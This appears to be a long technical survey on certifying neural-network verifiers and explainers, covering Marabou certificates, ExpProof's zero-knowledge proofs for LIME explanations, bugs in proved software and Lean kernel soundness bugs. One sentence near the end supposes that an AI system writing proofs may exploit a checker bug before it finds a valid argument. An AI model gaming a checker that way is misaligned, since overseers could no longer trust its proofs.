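Certificates would not have caught the false proofs that SoundnessBench exposed in Marabou either. Those proofs were for vision transformers and networks with tanh units, whose smooth functions can't be split into linear pieces. Marabou approximates these functions but doesn't produce proofs for the approximations.

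### The price of exact arithmetic

Desmartin and colleagues compared the two checkers on networks that predict vehicle collisions and steer a robot. The times are averages per query:

| Benchmark | ReLU units | Certificates checked | Marabou's solving time | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

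Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates, so the tests found no case where the C++ checker accepted a bad proof. The Imandra checker took roughly 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker on the first benchmark and 900 times as long on the second. The paper instead compares the Imandra checker with Marabou's solving time and reports a slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times. Getting both an answer and an exact check would therefore take between five and six times as long as getting the answer alone.

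The researchers chose these benchmarks because they contain many problems that Marabou can solve quickly, and they left out 50 certificates of 5 MB or more. In a first comparison on the aircraft networks in 2023, the Imandra checker took about 150 times as long as the C++ checker, but it always finished in less than 40 minutes.

Desmartin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to exact arithmetic and to the checker's use of lists to store numbers. Lists make the proof easier, but reaching the thousandth number means passing the 999 before it. They had already tried a faster structure in 2023, and proving the checker correct with that structure looks like a practical way to save time without giving up exactness.

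They also suggest that checking time may grow in proportion to Marabou's solving time, whatever the size of the network, though they say this needs more study. The averages are weak evidence for this, because they would fit just as well if each certificate had a fixed overhead of about 25 seconds, for example for loading the file.

### Smaller certificates and other verifiers

Marabou records many lemmas that its proofs turn out not to need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes them as soon as Marabou finishes a leaf. The program finds which limits the leaf's vector uses, traces each one back to the lemma that produced it, and repeats this for the vectors that prove those lemmas. It then removes any lemma it has not reached.

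In their example, the question is whether $y=f_2+2f_3$ can be −1 or less. It cannot, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Marabou first learns two lemmas, that $f_2$ is at most 0 and that $b_3$, the input of unit 3, is at most 0. It then finds the combined equation

$$-f_1+b_3-2f_2-4f_3+2y=0$$

The maximum value of the left side is −2. Since $f_2$ has a negative coefficient, only its lower limit affects this maximum, so the first lemma is unnecessary. The proof uses the second lemma for the upper limit of $b_3$ but doesn't need it, because with $b_3$'s original limit of 1, the maximum is −1, which is still below zero. A further step of the method removes unneeded dependencies like this one.

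An even shorter proof exists, since the equation $y-f_2-2f_3=0$ is a contradiction by itself. The method does not find it because it only simplifies the proof that Marabou found. Even so, the best version made certificates 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to Marabou's running time.

The Imandra checker cannot yet benefit much from this method, which removes lemmas, because the certificates in the 2025 Imandra tests contained no ReLU lemmas. A proof that the lemma-checking code is correct would let users combine the two improvements.

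In 2023 Desmartin and colleagues knew of no neural network verifier except Marabou that produced proofs, and in November 2025 Isac and colleagues still counted only a handful of attempts. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses proofs for methods that analyse a simplified version of the network. In principle, any verifier that splits ReLU units and refutes each case with linear equations could write a proof as a tree with a vector at each leaf. Much of the work would be making the program record a justification for every shortcut it takes. Isac and colleagues had to turn off several of Marabou's own shortcuts for their first experiments.

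### Where the checking stops

Once a checker examines every answer, trust in the verifier depends on the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) therefore recommends that the checker ideally be proved sound. But the proof's guarantee still relies on other software, including Imandra's prover and the program that reads the certificate from a file. A fast version of the checker also relies on the tool that extracts it to OCaml, the OCaml compiler, and Zarith, the library that does the exact arithmetic. Researchers could prove some of these correct, but to do so they would need another prover or compiler.

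In practice, it is reasonable to trust most of this software without checking it further. A compiler bug can let a false answer through only if Marabou makes a mistake and the bug hides that particular mistake, which is unlikely if the two errors are unrelated. The C++ checker is less protected because it is part of Marabou and also rounds its numbers, so one cause could affect both programs. Repeating the Imandra proof in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, which Desmartin and colleagues consider possible, would reduce the dependence on a single prover.

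An error in translating the network into equations can do harm even if the verifier and the checker make no mistakes. Suppose the last weight from unit 2 in the toy network is 5, but the query contains 2. The vector (0,0,1) still proves that the equations in the query have no solution with $y$ between 4 and 5, and the checker correctly accepts it. But for the input (0,1), both units of the real network output 1, and $y$ is 5 − 1 = 4, which is in the dangerous range.

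Marabou's preprocessing raises the same problem. It simplifies the query, and in the 2022 version the certificate did not cover this step. If preprocessing wrongly tightens a limit, the answer can be false even if every later step is correct. A certificate by itself is therefore little help in establishing claim 4, that the model analysed is the model in service.

Desmartin and colleagues plan to connect their theorem to Vehicle, a language for specifying what a network should do, through a translator that is also proved correct. This translator matters more for safety than another proof about the compiler. Until it exists, a second team could write its own program to build the equations from the network file and compare them with those in the certificate. That check is simple only if Marabou's preprocessing is switched off or records its changes.

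### Certifying a whole explanation

The average explanation for a handwritten digit contains 71 of the 784 pixels and leaves the other 713 free. If the explainer tests one pixel at a time, it receives 713 "proved" answers, but only the last needs a certificate. That answer covers all 713 free pixels at once, so it shows by itself that the 71 pixels in the explanation are sufficient.

The counterexamples the explainer found show that none of the 71 pixels is redundant, except possibly any that it kept only because the verifier ran out of time.

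Each Marabou certificate covers one question, such as whether 3 can score at least as high as the predicted 8, so ruling out all nine other digits takes nine certificates. The Imandra checker would need just under four minutes to check them, at 25 seconds per certificate. Certifying all 713 answers would take 6,417 certificates and about 45 hours of checking.

These figures could be too optimistic even for a digit network with only 20 ReLU units. It has far more inputs than the networks Desmartin and colleagues tested, and the last query is usually hard because so many pixels can vary. Marabou would also have to write a certificate for every query, but it currently writes none when preprocessing alone settles the query.

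Certificates of this kind look impractical for the largest digit network that De Palma and colleagues explained, which has about 230,000 ReLU units. Each leaf needs one number per equation, and there are about two equations per unit, so at eight bytes per number, one leaf would take up 3.7 MB. A tree with 13,000 leaves, the average in the aircraft tests, would need nearly 50 GB. Storing only the nonzero numbers might reduce this a great deal, but every certificate in the Imandra tests was smaller than 5 MB.

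For a small network, finding the explanation with a fast tool such as FaVeX and using Marabou only for the final nine certificates would probably take the least computation. An error in FaVeX could then waste time or make the explanation longer than necessary, but it could not get a false claim of sufficiency past the check. Marabou might also fail to prove a claim that the faster verifier had proved, which would leave the explanation without a certificate.

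Desmartin and colleagues produced certificates for individual properties of controllers and did not test their checker on explanations. A certified explanation would also need a proof that the nine results together imply sufficiency, and that each query fixes the 71 pixels and lets the others vary by the promised amount. Hurault and Marques-Silva proved the corresponding steps in Coq for monotonic classifiers, where the explainer needs no verifier. For a neural network, this extra proof would be short compared with the certificates, but necessary. If the program that writes the queries fixed a free pixel by mistake, all nine certificates could pass even though changing that pixel changed the predicted digit.

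## Cryptographic proof that an explanation was computed as promised

Checking one of Marabou's certificates requires the network's equations, which a bank that refuses a loan will not give the applicant because it treats its model as a trade secret. The bank also has a reason to distort its explanation, since an honest one might help the applicant prove discrimination in court. The applicant therefore has to rely on the bank's explanation without being able to recompute it.

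Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue against using explanations of this kind between parties with opposed interests, mainly because a decision has no single true explanation. Even the three-input pump controller had two correct ones. They argue that this ambiguity gives a firm enough freedom to have both the accurate model and the incontestable explanations it wants, without having to attack any particular explanation method.

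*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower part of the problem, which is whether the explanation was computed as promised. A bank could decide with one model and explain with another, swap models after an audit, adjust the settings until the explanation looks harmless, or not run the explanation algorithm at all. Looking for contradictions might expose this, but it requires many decisions and explanations, and a customer who has been refused once has only one of each. With ExpProof, the bank sends a cryptographic proof with the explanation.

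### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation.

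The start date of the Article 86 right to an explanation is not entirely clear. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, did not postpone Article 86, but it delayed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to which the right applies.

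The amendment also exempts systems already in service on that date from the Act unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would let a private bank install a scoring system in 2027, leave its design unchanged and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Its customers might still have a right to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no such right.

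Neither the article nor the amendment prescribes a method, and a manual for businesses from the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) notes that Article 86 contains no detailed instructions on how to comply. The European consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must be able to use the explanation to challenge the decision. That would be difficult if they could not tell whether the explanation came from the model used to refuse them.

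### How LIME explains a refusal

ExpProof uses LIME. For an applicant with data $x$ and a model $f$, LIME fits its linear model as follows:

1. Draw $n$ artificial applicants $z_1,\dots,z_n$ at random around $x$.
2. Give each a weight that shrinks with its distance from $x$, $\pi_i=\exp(-\lVert x-z_i\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$.
3. Run the model on each of them.
4. Find the coefficients $w$ that minimise

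$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\bigl(f(z_i)-w^{\top}z_i\bigr)^2+\lVert w\rVert_1$$

5. Report the $K$ features with the largest coefficients, ignoring signs.

The first term measures how badly the linear model matches the real one. The second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and it pushes small coefficients to zero, which keeps the explanation short. Statisticians call this kind of fit LASSO.

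The bank chooses the number of samples, how far they spread, the bandwidth $\sigma$ and the length $K$, among other settings. Each choice can change which features the applicant sees. Each run also draws different samples, which can change the features too, so the bank could repeat the run until it liked the result.

### Committing to the model, then proving the run

A cryptographic commitment is a short string computed from secret data. It reveals nothing about the data, and nobody can feasibly find other data that fits the same string. Before serving any customers, the bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights and another to a secret random number $r_p$. The network's design is public, as are the LIME settings in the printed protocol.

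Then, for each applicant:

1. The applicant sends their data and a random number $r_v$.
2. The bank adds $r_p$ and $r_v$ to make a key, and a hash function turns the key into the random numbers for LIME's samples. The bank fixed $r_p$ before it saw $r_v$, so it cannot redraw the samples until they suit it.
3. The bank runs the model on the applicant and on every sample, fits the linear model, and sends back the decision, the explanation and a proof.
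4. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitments.

The proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. It shows that the bank knows weights that match the commitment, and that running the model and LIME with those weights gives this decision and this explanation. An honest bank can always convince an honest applicant, and the chance that a dishonest bank passes off a false statement is negligible. The applicant learns nothing about the weights beyond what the decision and explanation reveal.

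ExpProof uses the proof system Halo2, which arranges every intermediate value of the computation in a table, here with $2^{18}$ (about 262,000) rows. Halo2 treats each column as the values of a polynomial, so the rules of the computation become equations between polynomials. The bank commits to the polynomials and then shows that the equations hold at one random point. Different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so a table with a wrong entry would almost certainly fail this check. The applicant checks a few values instead of repeating the computation.

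### Making LIME cheap enough to prove

These proofs work on whole numbers and handle addition and multiplication well, but little else. Yadav and colleagues therefore had to round the weights of their neural networks to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. They replaced the exponential in the distance weights with a table of precomputed values. They also tried omitting the distance weights, and drawing the samples evenly from a box instead of from a bell curve.

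For the fitting step, the proof does not repeat the search for the best coefficients. It only checks that the bank's coefficients are close to the best. Write $X$ for the samples, $y$ for the model's outputs and $\alpha$ for the strength of the penalty. Leaving out the constant term, the two quantities to compare are

$$p(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1,\qquad d(v)=-\frac{n}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2-v^{\top}y$$

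where no entry of $X^{\top}v$ may exceed $\alpha$ in size. For every allowed $v$, $d(v)$ is at most the smallest possible value of $p$. If the bank supplies a $v$ for which $p(w)-d(v)\le\epsilon$, its coefficients are within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, however it found them.

For example, suppose a single feature takes the values 1 and −1 in two samples, the model outputs 1 and −1 for them, and $\alpha=0.5$. The best coefficient is 0.5, with $p=0.375$. The vector $v=(-0.25,\,0.25)$ also gives $d=0.375$, so the gap is zero. If rounding changed the coefficient to 0.4, $p$ would be 0.38 and the gap 0.005. A checker with $\epsilon=0.01$ would accept 0.4 but reject a coefficient of 0, for which the gap is 0.125.

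The tolerance also lets a dishonest bank choose any coefficient from about 0.36 to 0.64 in this example and still pass, which might be enough to change the order of two features of similar importance. The tolerance is public, so an expert can object if it is too large.

Yadav and colleagues also developed BorderLIME, a variant of LIME for applicants whose data is far from the point where the model's decision would change. All the samples around such an applicant get the same answer, so LIME has nothing to explain. BorderLIME moves outward from the applicant's data in several random directions, in fixed-length steps, until the model's answer changes. It then runs LIME around the nearest point where the answer changed. An earlier method searched ring by ring and needed many more runs of the model, and the proof would have to cover each run.

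The step length is supposed to be the stability radius, the largest distance within which no applicant's decision changes. If real applicants can be arbitrarily close to the boundary, that distance is zero. In the experiments, Yadav and colleagues instead tried six lengths from 0.01 to 0.15 and used the smallest one that let the search succeed for all 50 test applicants.

### Time, size and fidelity

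They tested ExpProof on three standard datasets about people's income and credit, with 14, 20 and 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 ReLU units, and the random forests had five or six trees. Each explanation used 300 samples and listed five features. The table shows the averages for the version with bell-curve samples and no distance weights, which Yadav and colleagues consider the most practical:

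| Model | Method | Making the proof | Checking it | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.25 KB |

The applicant needs little computation to check a proof, which is about as large as a short text document. Generating the proofs is practical for the bank with models of this size. If 1,000 refused applicants asked for an explanation on the same day, the test server, with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory, would need 19.5 hours for the network with LIME and 141 hours for the forest with BorderLIME. But these models are tiny, and each proof has to cover 301 runs of the model, so larger models would quickly require a lot of computation.

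To measure fidelity, Yadav and colleagues drew 1,000 points near each applicant and counted how often the linear model and the real model agreed. They give the results only as charts. The versions of ordinary LIME had nearly the same fidelity, and BorderLIME matched or beat them. Fidelity was higher with 5,000 samples than with 300, but the proving times are for 300 samples.

Dropping the distance weights unsurprisingly did little harm, since every weight lies between 0.93 and 1. This narrow range follows from setting $\sigma$ to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features and using box samples that differ from the applicant by at most 0.2 in any feature. A test with more widely spread samples would better show whether a bank can safely leave the weights out.

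The measure also has a weakness, because an empty explanation can get a perfect score. For an applicant far from the boundary, all 1,000 points get a refusal, so a linear model that ignores every feature and always predicts a refusal scores 100%.

### A valid proof of a misleading explanation

Suppose a random forest approves applicants from one district only if their income is at least 1 on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Applicants from anywhere else need an income of only −1. The forest refuses a woman from that district with an income of 0.9.

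ExpProof's printed algorithm shifts every feature by a small random amount. With box samples, her income varies from 0.7 to 1.1, and some of the artificial applicants are approved. The district feature, coded as 1 for her district and 0 for all others, varies from 0.8 to 1.2. If the trees split at 0.5, every artificial applicant still counts as living in her district. LIME therefore gives income a positive coefficient and the district a coefficient at or close to zero. She learns that her income was too low, and the proof is valid.

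Yet someone from another district with the same income would get the loan. The only abductive explanation is {district, income}, since neither feature alone guarantees the refusal. The bank ran LIME as promised, on the right model, but the result hides the effect of the district, which the applicant would most want to know about. The usual LIME software can avoid this fault by drawing districts from the training data, but the proof would have to cover that step too.

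ExpProof gives evidence that the program implements the algorithm and that the model analysed is the deployed model, which are two of the six claims. It cannot show that a LIME explanation is sufficient, because LIME does not guarantee sufficiency.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They argue that explanations between opposed parties must be faithful, stable, resistant to attacks, and verifiable while the model stays secret, and that ExpProof meets only the last condition. They also warn that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless explanations. For example, it could train the model to behave fairly on odd combinations of values, which are common among LIME's artificial applicants and rare among real ones. As a remedy, they suggest a zero-knowledge proof of how the bank trained the model. That would help only if somebody also examined the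 training procedure and the data, since the bank could prove that it followed a procedure that was itself bad.

The bank can also choose flattering settings for LIME before it commits to them. ExpProof improves on this by preventing the bank from changing the settings for each customer, but the bank still has the freedom of choice that worries Bordt and colleagues.

Another risk is a bug in the circuit, the list of arithmetic rules that the proof enforces. A proof from a faulty circuit would still pass, because it shows only that the bank followed the circuit. ExpProof has about 3,700 lines of code. In the printed pseudocode, the step for the distance weights multiplies $x$ by each sample where LIME needs the squared distance, and BorderLIME's search starts from zero instead of from the applicant's data. These may only be slips in the write-up, and others can check the code, which Yadav and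 colleagues have published.

### Whether the committed model makes the decisions

The proof covers both the decision and the explanation, so an applicant can compare the proved decision with the one in the bank's letter. If the bank secretly used a stricter model to reject someone the committed model would have approved, it could not produce a valid proof of that rejection.

Favouritism is harder to catch. If the bank approves a well-connected applicant whom the committed model would refuse, that applicant has no reason to ask for a proof. An auditor would have to request proofs for a sample of all decisions, including approvals. The input data also needs checking, since applicants do not supply all of it. If the bank adds a wrong figure from a credit agency, the proof will still be valid, because it only covers how the model processed the data it was given.

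A commitment is probably most useful when combined with an ordinary audit. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can inspect the model and test it for discrimination without any cryptography, but cannot stop the bank from replacing it afterward. If the auditor also confirms that the model matches the published commitment, every later proof shows the customer that the audited model made the decision. The bank would need a new commitment, and presumably a new audit, each time it retrained the model.

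A bank could also prove that an explanation is sufficient, which is a stronger guarantee than proving a LIME run. Yadav and colleagues suggest designing explanation algorithms that take little compute to prove, and the algorithm for monotonic classifiers from the Coq case seems a good candidate. With 23 features, it needs 46 runs of the model instead of 300, and no fitting. The customer would also need to know that the secret model is monotonic, which a zero-knowledge proof can establish for a ReLU network by showing that none of its connections has a negative weight. The bank might lose some accuracy if it had to give up a better model to meet this condition. To stop the bank from picking the least embarrassing of several correct explanations, the two random numbers could decide the order in which the algorithm frees the features.

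## Proved software that failed in use

Proved explainers are too new to have a long record in service, but researchers have worked on proving ordinary software correct since the late 1960s and have argued about the value of such proofs for almost as long. The philosopher James Fetzer made the most sweeping objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm by reasoning alone because it is abstract, but cannot be certain how a running program will behave because it is a physical process. He concluded that program verification was "not even a theoretical possibility" as a completely reliable way to guarantee performance. A proof about the pump controller, for example, cannot stop its chip from overheating.

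### What a conditional proof is worth

In *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's target a straw man, arguing that people who verify programs do not claim an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had claimed just that. In 1969 Hoare called programming "an exact science" in which people can deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. He added "in any given environment", which some people left out when they quoted him. Hoare's claim holds if the environment is a mathematical description of a computer, but Fetzer was right that it does not hold for a physical computer.

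Fetzer's reply also narrowed the dispute. He separated absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is not conclusive. He objected to people who pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

The logician Jon Barwise gave the best answer to him in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Barwise argued that program verification is applied mathematics, and that all applied mathematics is conditional. The theorem establishes that the program does what its specification requires if the computer behaves like the model. Nobody can prove that the computer behaves like the model, but there can be good evidence that it does. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most other models because people build the machines and understand them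 well.

A conditional proof still rules out every error that would contradict the theorem. Any remaining errors must be in something the proof assumed, so testers know where to look. Fetzer and Barwise would both expect testers to find bugs in proved software, but only Barwise's answer implies that the bugs will be in the proof's assumptions.

### Random programs for eleven compilers

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs to test compilers (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they didn't need to know the right output in advance. This works only if the program has a single correct meaning. The C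 standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer, and much of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used, had 281 of the bugs, including at least 124 in the middle end, which optimises the program.

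The most common cause was a faulty check on whether an optimisation was safe. A compiler can safely shorten "x equals 5 or x is below 8" to "x is below 8". LLVM also shortened "x equals 0 or x is below −3" to "x is below −3", which changes the result from true to false when x is 0. It had compared 0 with −3 as unsigned 32-bit numbers, where −3 is read as more than four billion.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in the part that reads the source code, called the front end, which the proof did not yet cover. One bug affected a test of whether −1 is at most "1 and x". In C, "1 and x" is 0 or 1, so the test should always succeed, but it failed because CompCert mishandled the sign in the comparison. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover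 conversions of this kind.

Two more bugs came from the specification. CompCert produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the PowerPC processor stores that number in 16 bits, so it cannot go below −32,768. The formal description of the processor omitted this limit, so the proof was valid but did not rule out the instruction. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

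Testing with Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, despite using about six years of processor time on the compiler. The proof is the most plausible explanation. CompCert does less than GCC, but this is a weaker explanation because TCC, a much simpler compiler without a proof, was buggier than GCC and LLVM. The skill of CompCert's developers does not easily explain the result either, since the same project produced the front end, which did have bugs. The evidence does not cover all C programs, because Csmith generated no floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions.

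### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, so the service continues if one fails. The protocols that keep these copies consistent are hard to program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied how well proofs work for such systems. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Over more than eight months, they read the code and specifications, duplicated and dropped network packets, simulated disk errors, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

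They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. The table compares where the bugs were with the results for CompCert, leaving out CompCert's crashes:

| Location | CompCert | Distributed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Proved compiler passes or protocols | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 2 | 2 |
| Unproved code around the proved part | 6 | 11 |
| Verification tools | not tested | 3 |

The 11 bugs were in or around the interface code, which connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Verdi's interface code assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, so a request that arrived in pieces crashed the server. When Verdi saved its data, it erased the old copy before the new one was safely on disk, and a crash between the two steps lost the data.

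One of the 11 bugs does not fit its row well. When a Verdi server recovers from a failure, another server uses a recursive function to list the entries it missed. The function was extracted from proved Coq code. With more than 500,000 missing entries, it used up the memory reserved for nested calls and crashed the server running it. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the bug to the runtime because the proof did not cover memory. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson replies to Fetzer, based partly on the CompCert results, that the evidence "suggests that bugs are not discovered in verified code". That claim is true of Verdi only if running out of memory does not count as a bug.

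In *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, Paulson (2025) is more careful about what a specification leaves out. He points out that even sorting a list has several requirements. The output must be in order and contain the same items as the input, and real users also need limits on time and memory.

IronFleet's specification had a similar gap because it did not require the system to execute each request only once. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet contained code to ignore the duplicate. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded, although a request to add one to a counter could now add two. The developers replied that the property they had set out to prove did not include this requirement, and added a comment to make that clear.

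IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, had a bug that could make it accept any program as proved, even one that asserted a falsehood. The package shipped a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start. The verifier then printed a summary with no errors, followed by a message that the prover had died. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary and missed that message. The developers fixed the bug by making NuBuild look for that message first.

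For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports for four widely used, unproved systems and found that 12 of the 555 reported bugs were protocol bugs. This suggests that the proofs did prevent protocol bugs, but these are a small share of all bugs. About 70% of the reported bugs were in data storage and management tools, which all three proofs largely left out.

As Barwise's answer predicts, the bugs were concentrated in what the proofs assumed, namely the interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools. These typically amounted to only a few hundred lines, and tests aimed at them detected 13 of the 16 bugs without testing the proved code. In a more recent case, two bugs were found after a program was proved correct in Lean. A commenter in the discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026) notes that both were also outside the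 proof. One was a missing requirement that let an attacker block the service, and the other was a memory error in the C++ code that runs Lean programs.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Barwise also discusses a 1979 objection to verification, that mathematicians read one another's proofs but nobody will read a long, boring proof about a program. Proof assistants largely overcome this problem because a small program called the kernel checks every step. But a kernel can have a soundness bug, which lets it accept a proof of something false.

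On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1, whatever positive whole number one starts from. Mathematicians have tried to settle it for almost a century. The proof assistant Lean and an independent checker, Nanoda, both accepted the disproof, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*.

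The disproof was wrong. It used nested inductive types, whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. According to the release note for Lean 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), the kernel did not fully check such types when they had a parameter that served no purpose in the definition. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof on 28 July to a short proof of "False", from which any theorem follows, and reported it. The developers published a fix an hour later.

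Nanoda had an unrelated bug, since fixed, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to do this, but someone who wants a false proof accepted can look for a bug in each checker and combine them. A second checker therefore protects a developer checking their own work better than it protects a customer whose bank has a reason to cheat.

The week before, Lean had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. In September the security company Trail of Bits presented a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The proof exploited a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) states that this was not a soundness bug in the kernel.

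The Coq explainer does not depend on Lean, but Machine Logic notes that soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. A developer who proves an explainer correct by hand is unlikely to write the odd definitions that trigger such bugs by accident. The risk is probably higher when an AI system writes the proof, because it may find a bug in the checker before it finds a valid argument. Rechecking the proof after each kernel fix would take little effort.

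### The matching parts of an explainer

In an explainer, the code that reads a trained model from a file corresponds to CompCert's front end, and it can also make conversion errors. Suppose a decision tree tests whether a feature is below 0.1, and both the file and the live model store numbers with about seven digits. The threshold becomes about 0.1000000015. The live model rounds an input of 0.1 to the same number, so the input is not below the threshold. If the explainer keeps the input at higher precision, 0.1 is slightly below the threshold and follows the other branch. PyXAI's error in handling XGBoost's base score was also in the code that reads the model.

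The formal description of the PowerPC corresponds to an explainer's formal description of the model, which includes the range of each feature and the rule for ties. The assembler rejected the impossible instruction that CompCert produced, but an explanation usually goes straight to a person, who has no such check.

The interface code of the distributed systems plays the same role as the code that sends inputs to the classifier and returns its answers. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside a request by adding a line break. The server would then send two replies to one request, and the client would match every later reply to the wrong request.

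An explainer that calls a remote classifier could fail in the same way. Suppose the proved algorithm for monotonic classifiers is explaining why a bank refused a loan, and an old reply, "refused", is still unread. The algorithm tests the lowest income, for which the classifier returns "refused", and then the highest, for which it returns "approved". But the algorithm takes the old reply as the result for the lowest income, and the reply for the lowest income as the result for the highest. Both are "refused", so it omits income from the explanation, although a higher income would have secured the loan. Numbering the requests and replies would prevent this.

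Any explainer that reads a solver's output could repeat NuBuild's mistake if its code treats a crash or timeout as proof that no counterexample exists. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing installed verification tools with queries that should fail. A tester could ask an explainer whether the empty set is sufficient for a classifier known to output two different classes. The explainer should answer no. If the tester then removes the solver and asks again, the explainer should report an error.

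A developer can test an explainer's specification by deliberately changing the program, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. For example, the developer could replace the explainer with a program that always returns every feature. The set of all features is always sufficient, so if this program passes verification, the specification allows redundant features in the explanation.

Verdi's memory problem matters mainly for programs that list every explanation. The classifier with 20 yes-or-no features in the Coq case had 184,756 explanations for one decision. A similar classifier with 22 features, at least 11 of which must be 1, can have 705,432, more than the number of entries that crashed Verdi. A program proved to list every explanation could still run out of memory before it finished.

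The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, still test it. Paulson reports that they test the code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it does not cover, the system's speed, and how it works with other software. They also test proved functions to check that the specification describes what they intended.

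## Verified neural networks on real hardware

The bugs in verified software were mostly in the assumptions behind the proofs. Most proofs about neural networks assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers. Deployed networks nearly always use floating-point numbers and round after each operation, so a property proved for the real-number network can fail to hold for the deployed one.

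### One sum with two results

Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to $2^{24}$ (16,777,216), but the next number it can store is $2^{24}+2$. The computer rounds $2^{24}+1$ down to $2^{24}$, so the order of a sum matters:

$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}=0,\qquad (2^{24}-2^{24})+1=1$$

With real numbers, both results are 1. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so it also gives 1 both times, but it has the same problem at $2^{53}$.

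Suppose one unit of a network that reads road signs computes this sum, and call the result $d$. For a stop sign, the network gives "stop" a score of 5 and "go" a score of $3+10(1-d)$, which is 3 if $d$ is 1 and 13 if $d$ is 0. A verifier that uses real arithmetic will correctly prove that $d$ is 1 and the answer is "stop", but a car that adds from left to right in single precision will get 0 and drive on. The rounding error is less than a ten-millionth of the largest number in the sum, but the subtraction removes the large numbers, and the weight of 10 then makes the error bigger than the gap between the two scores.

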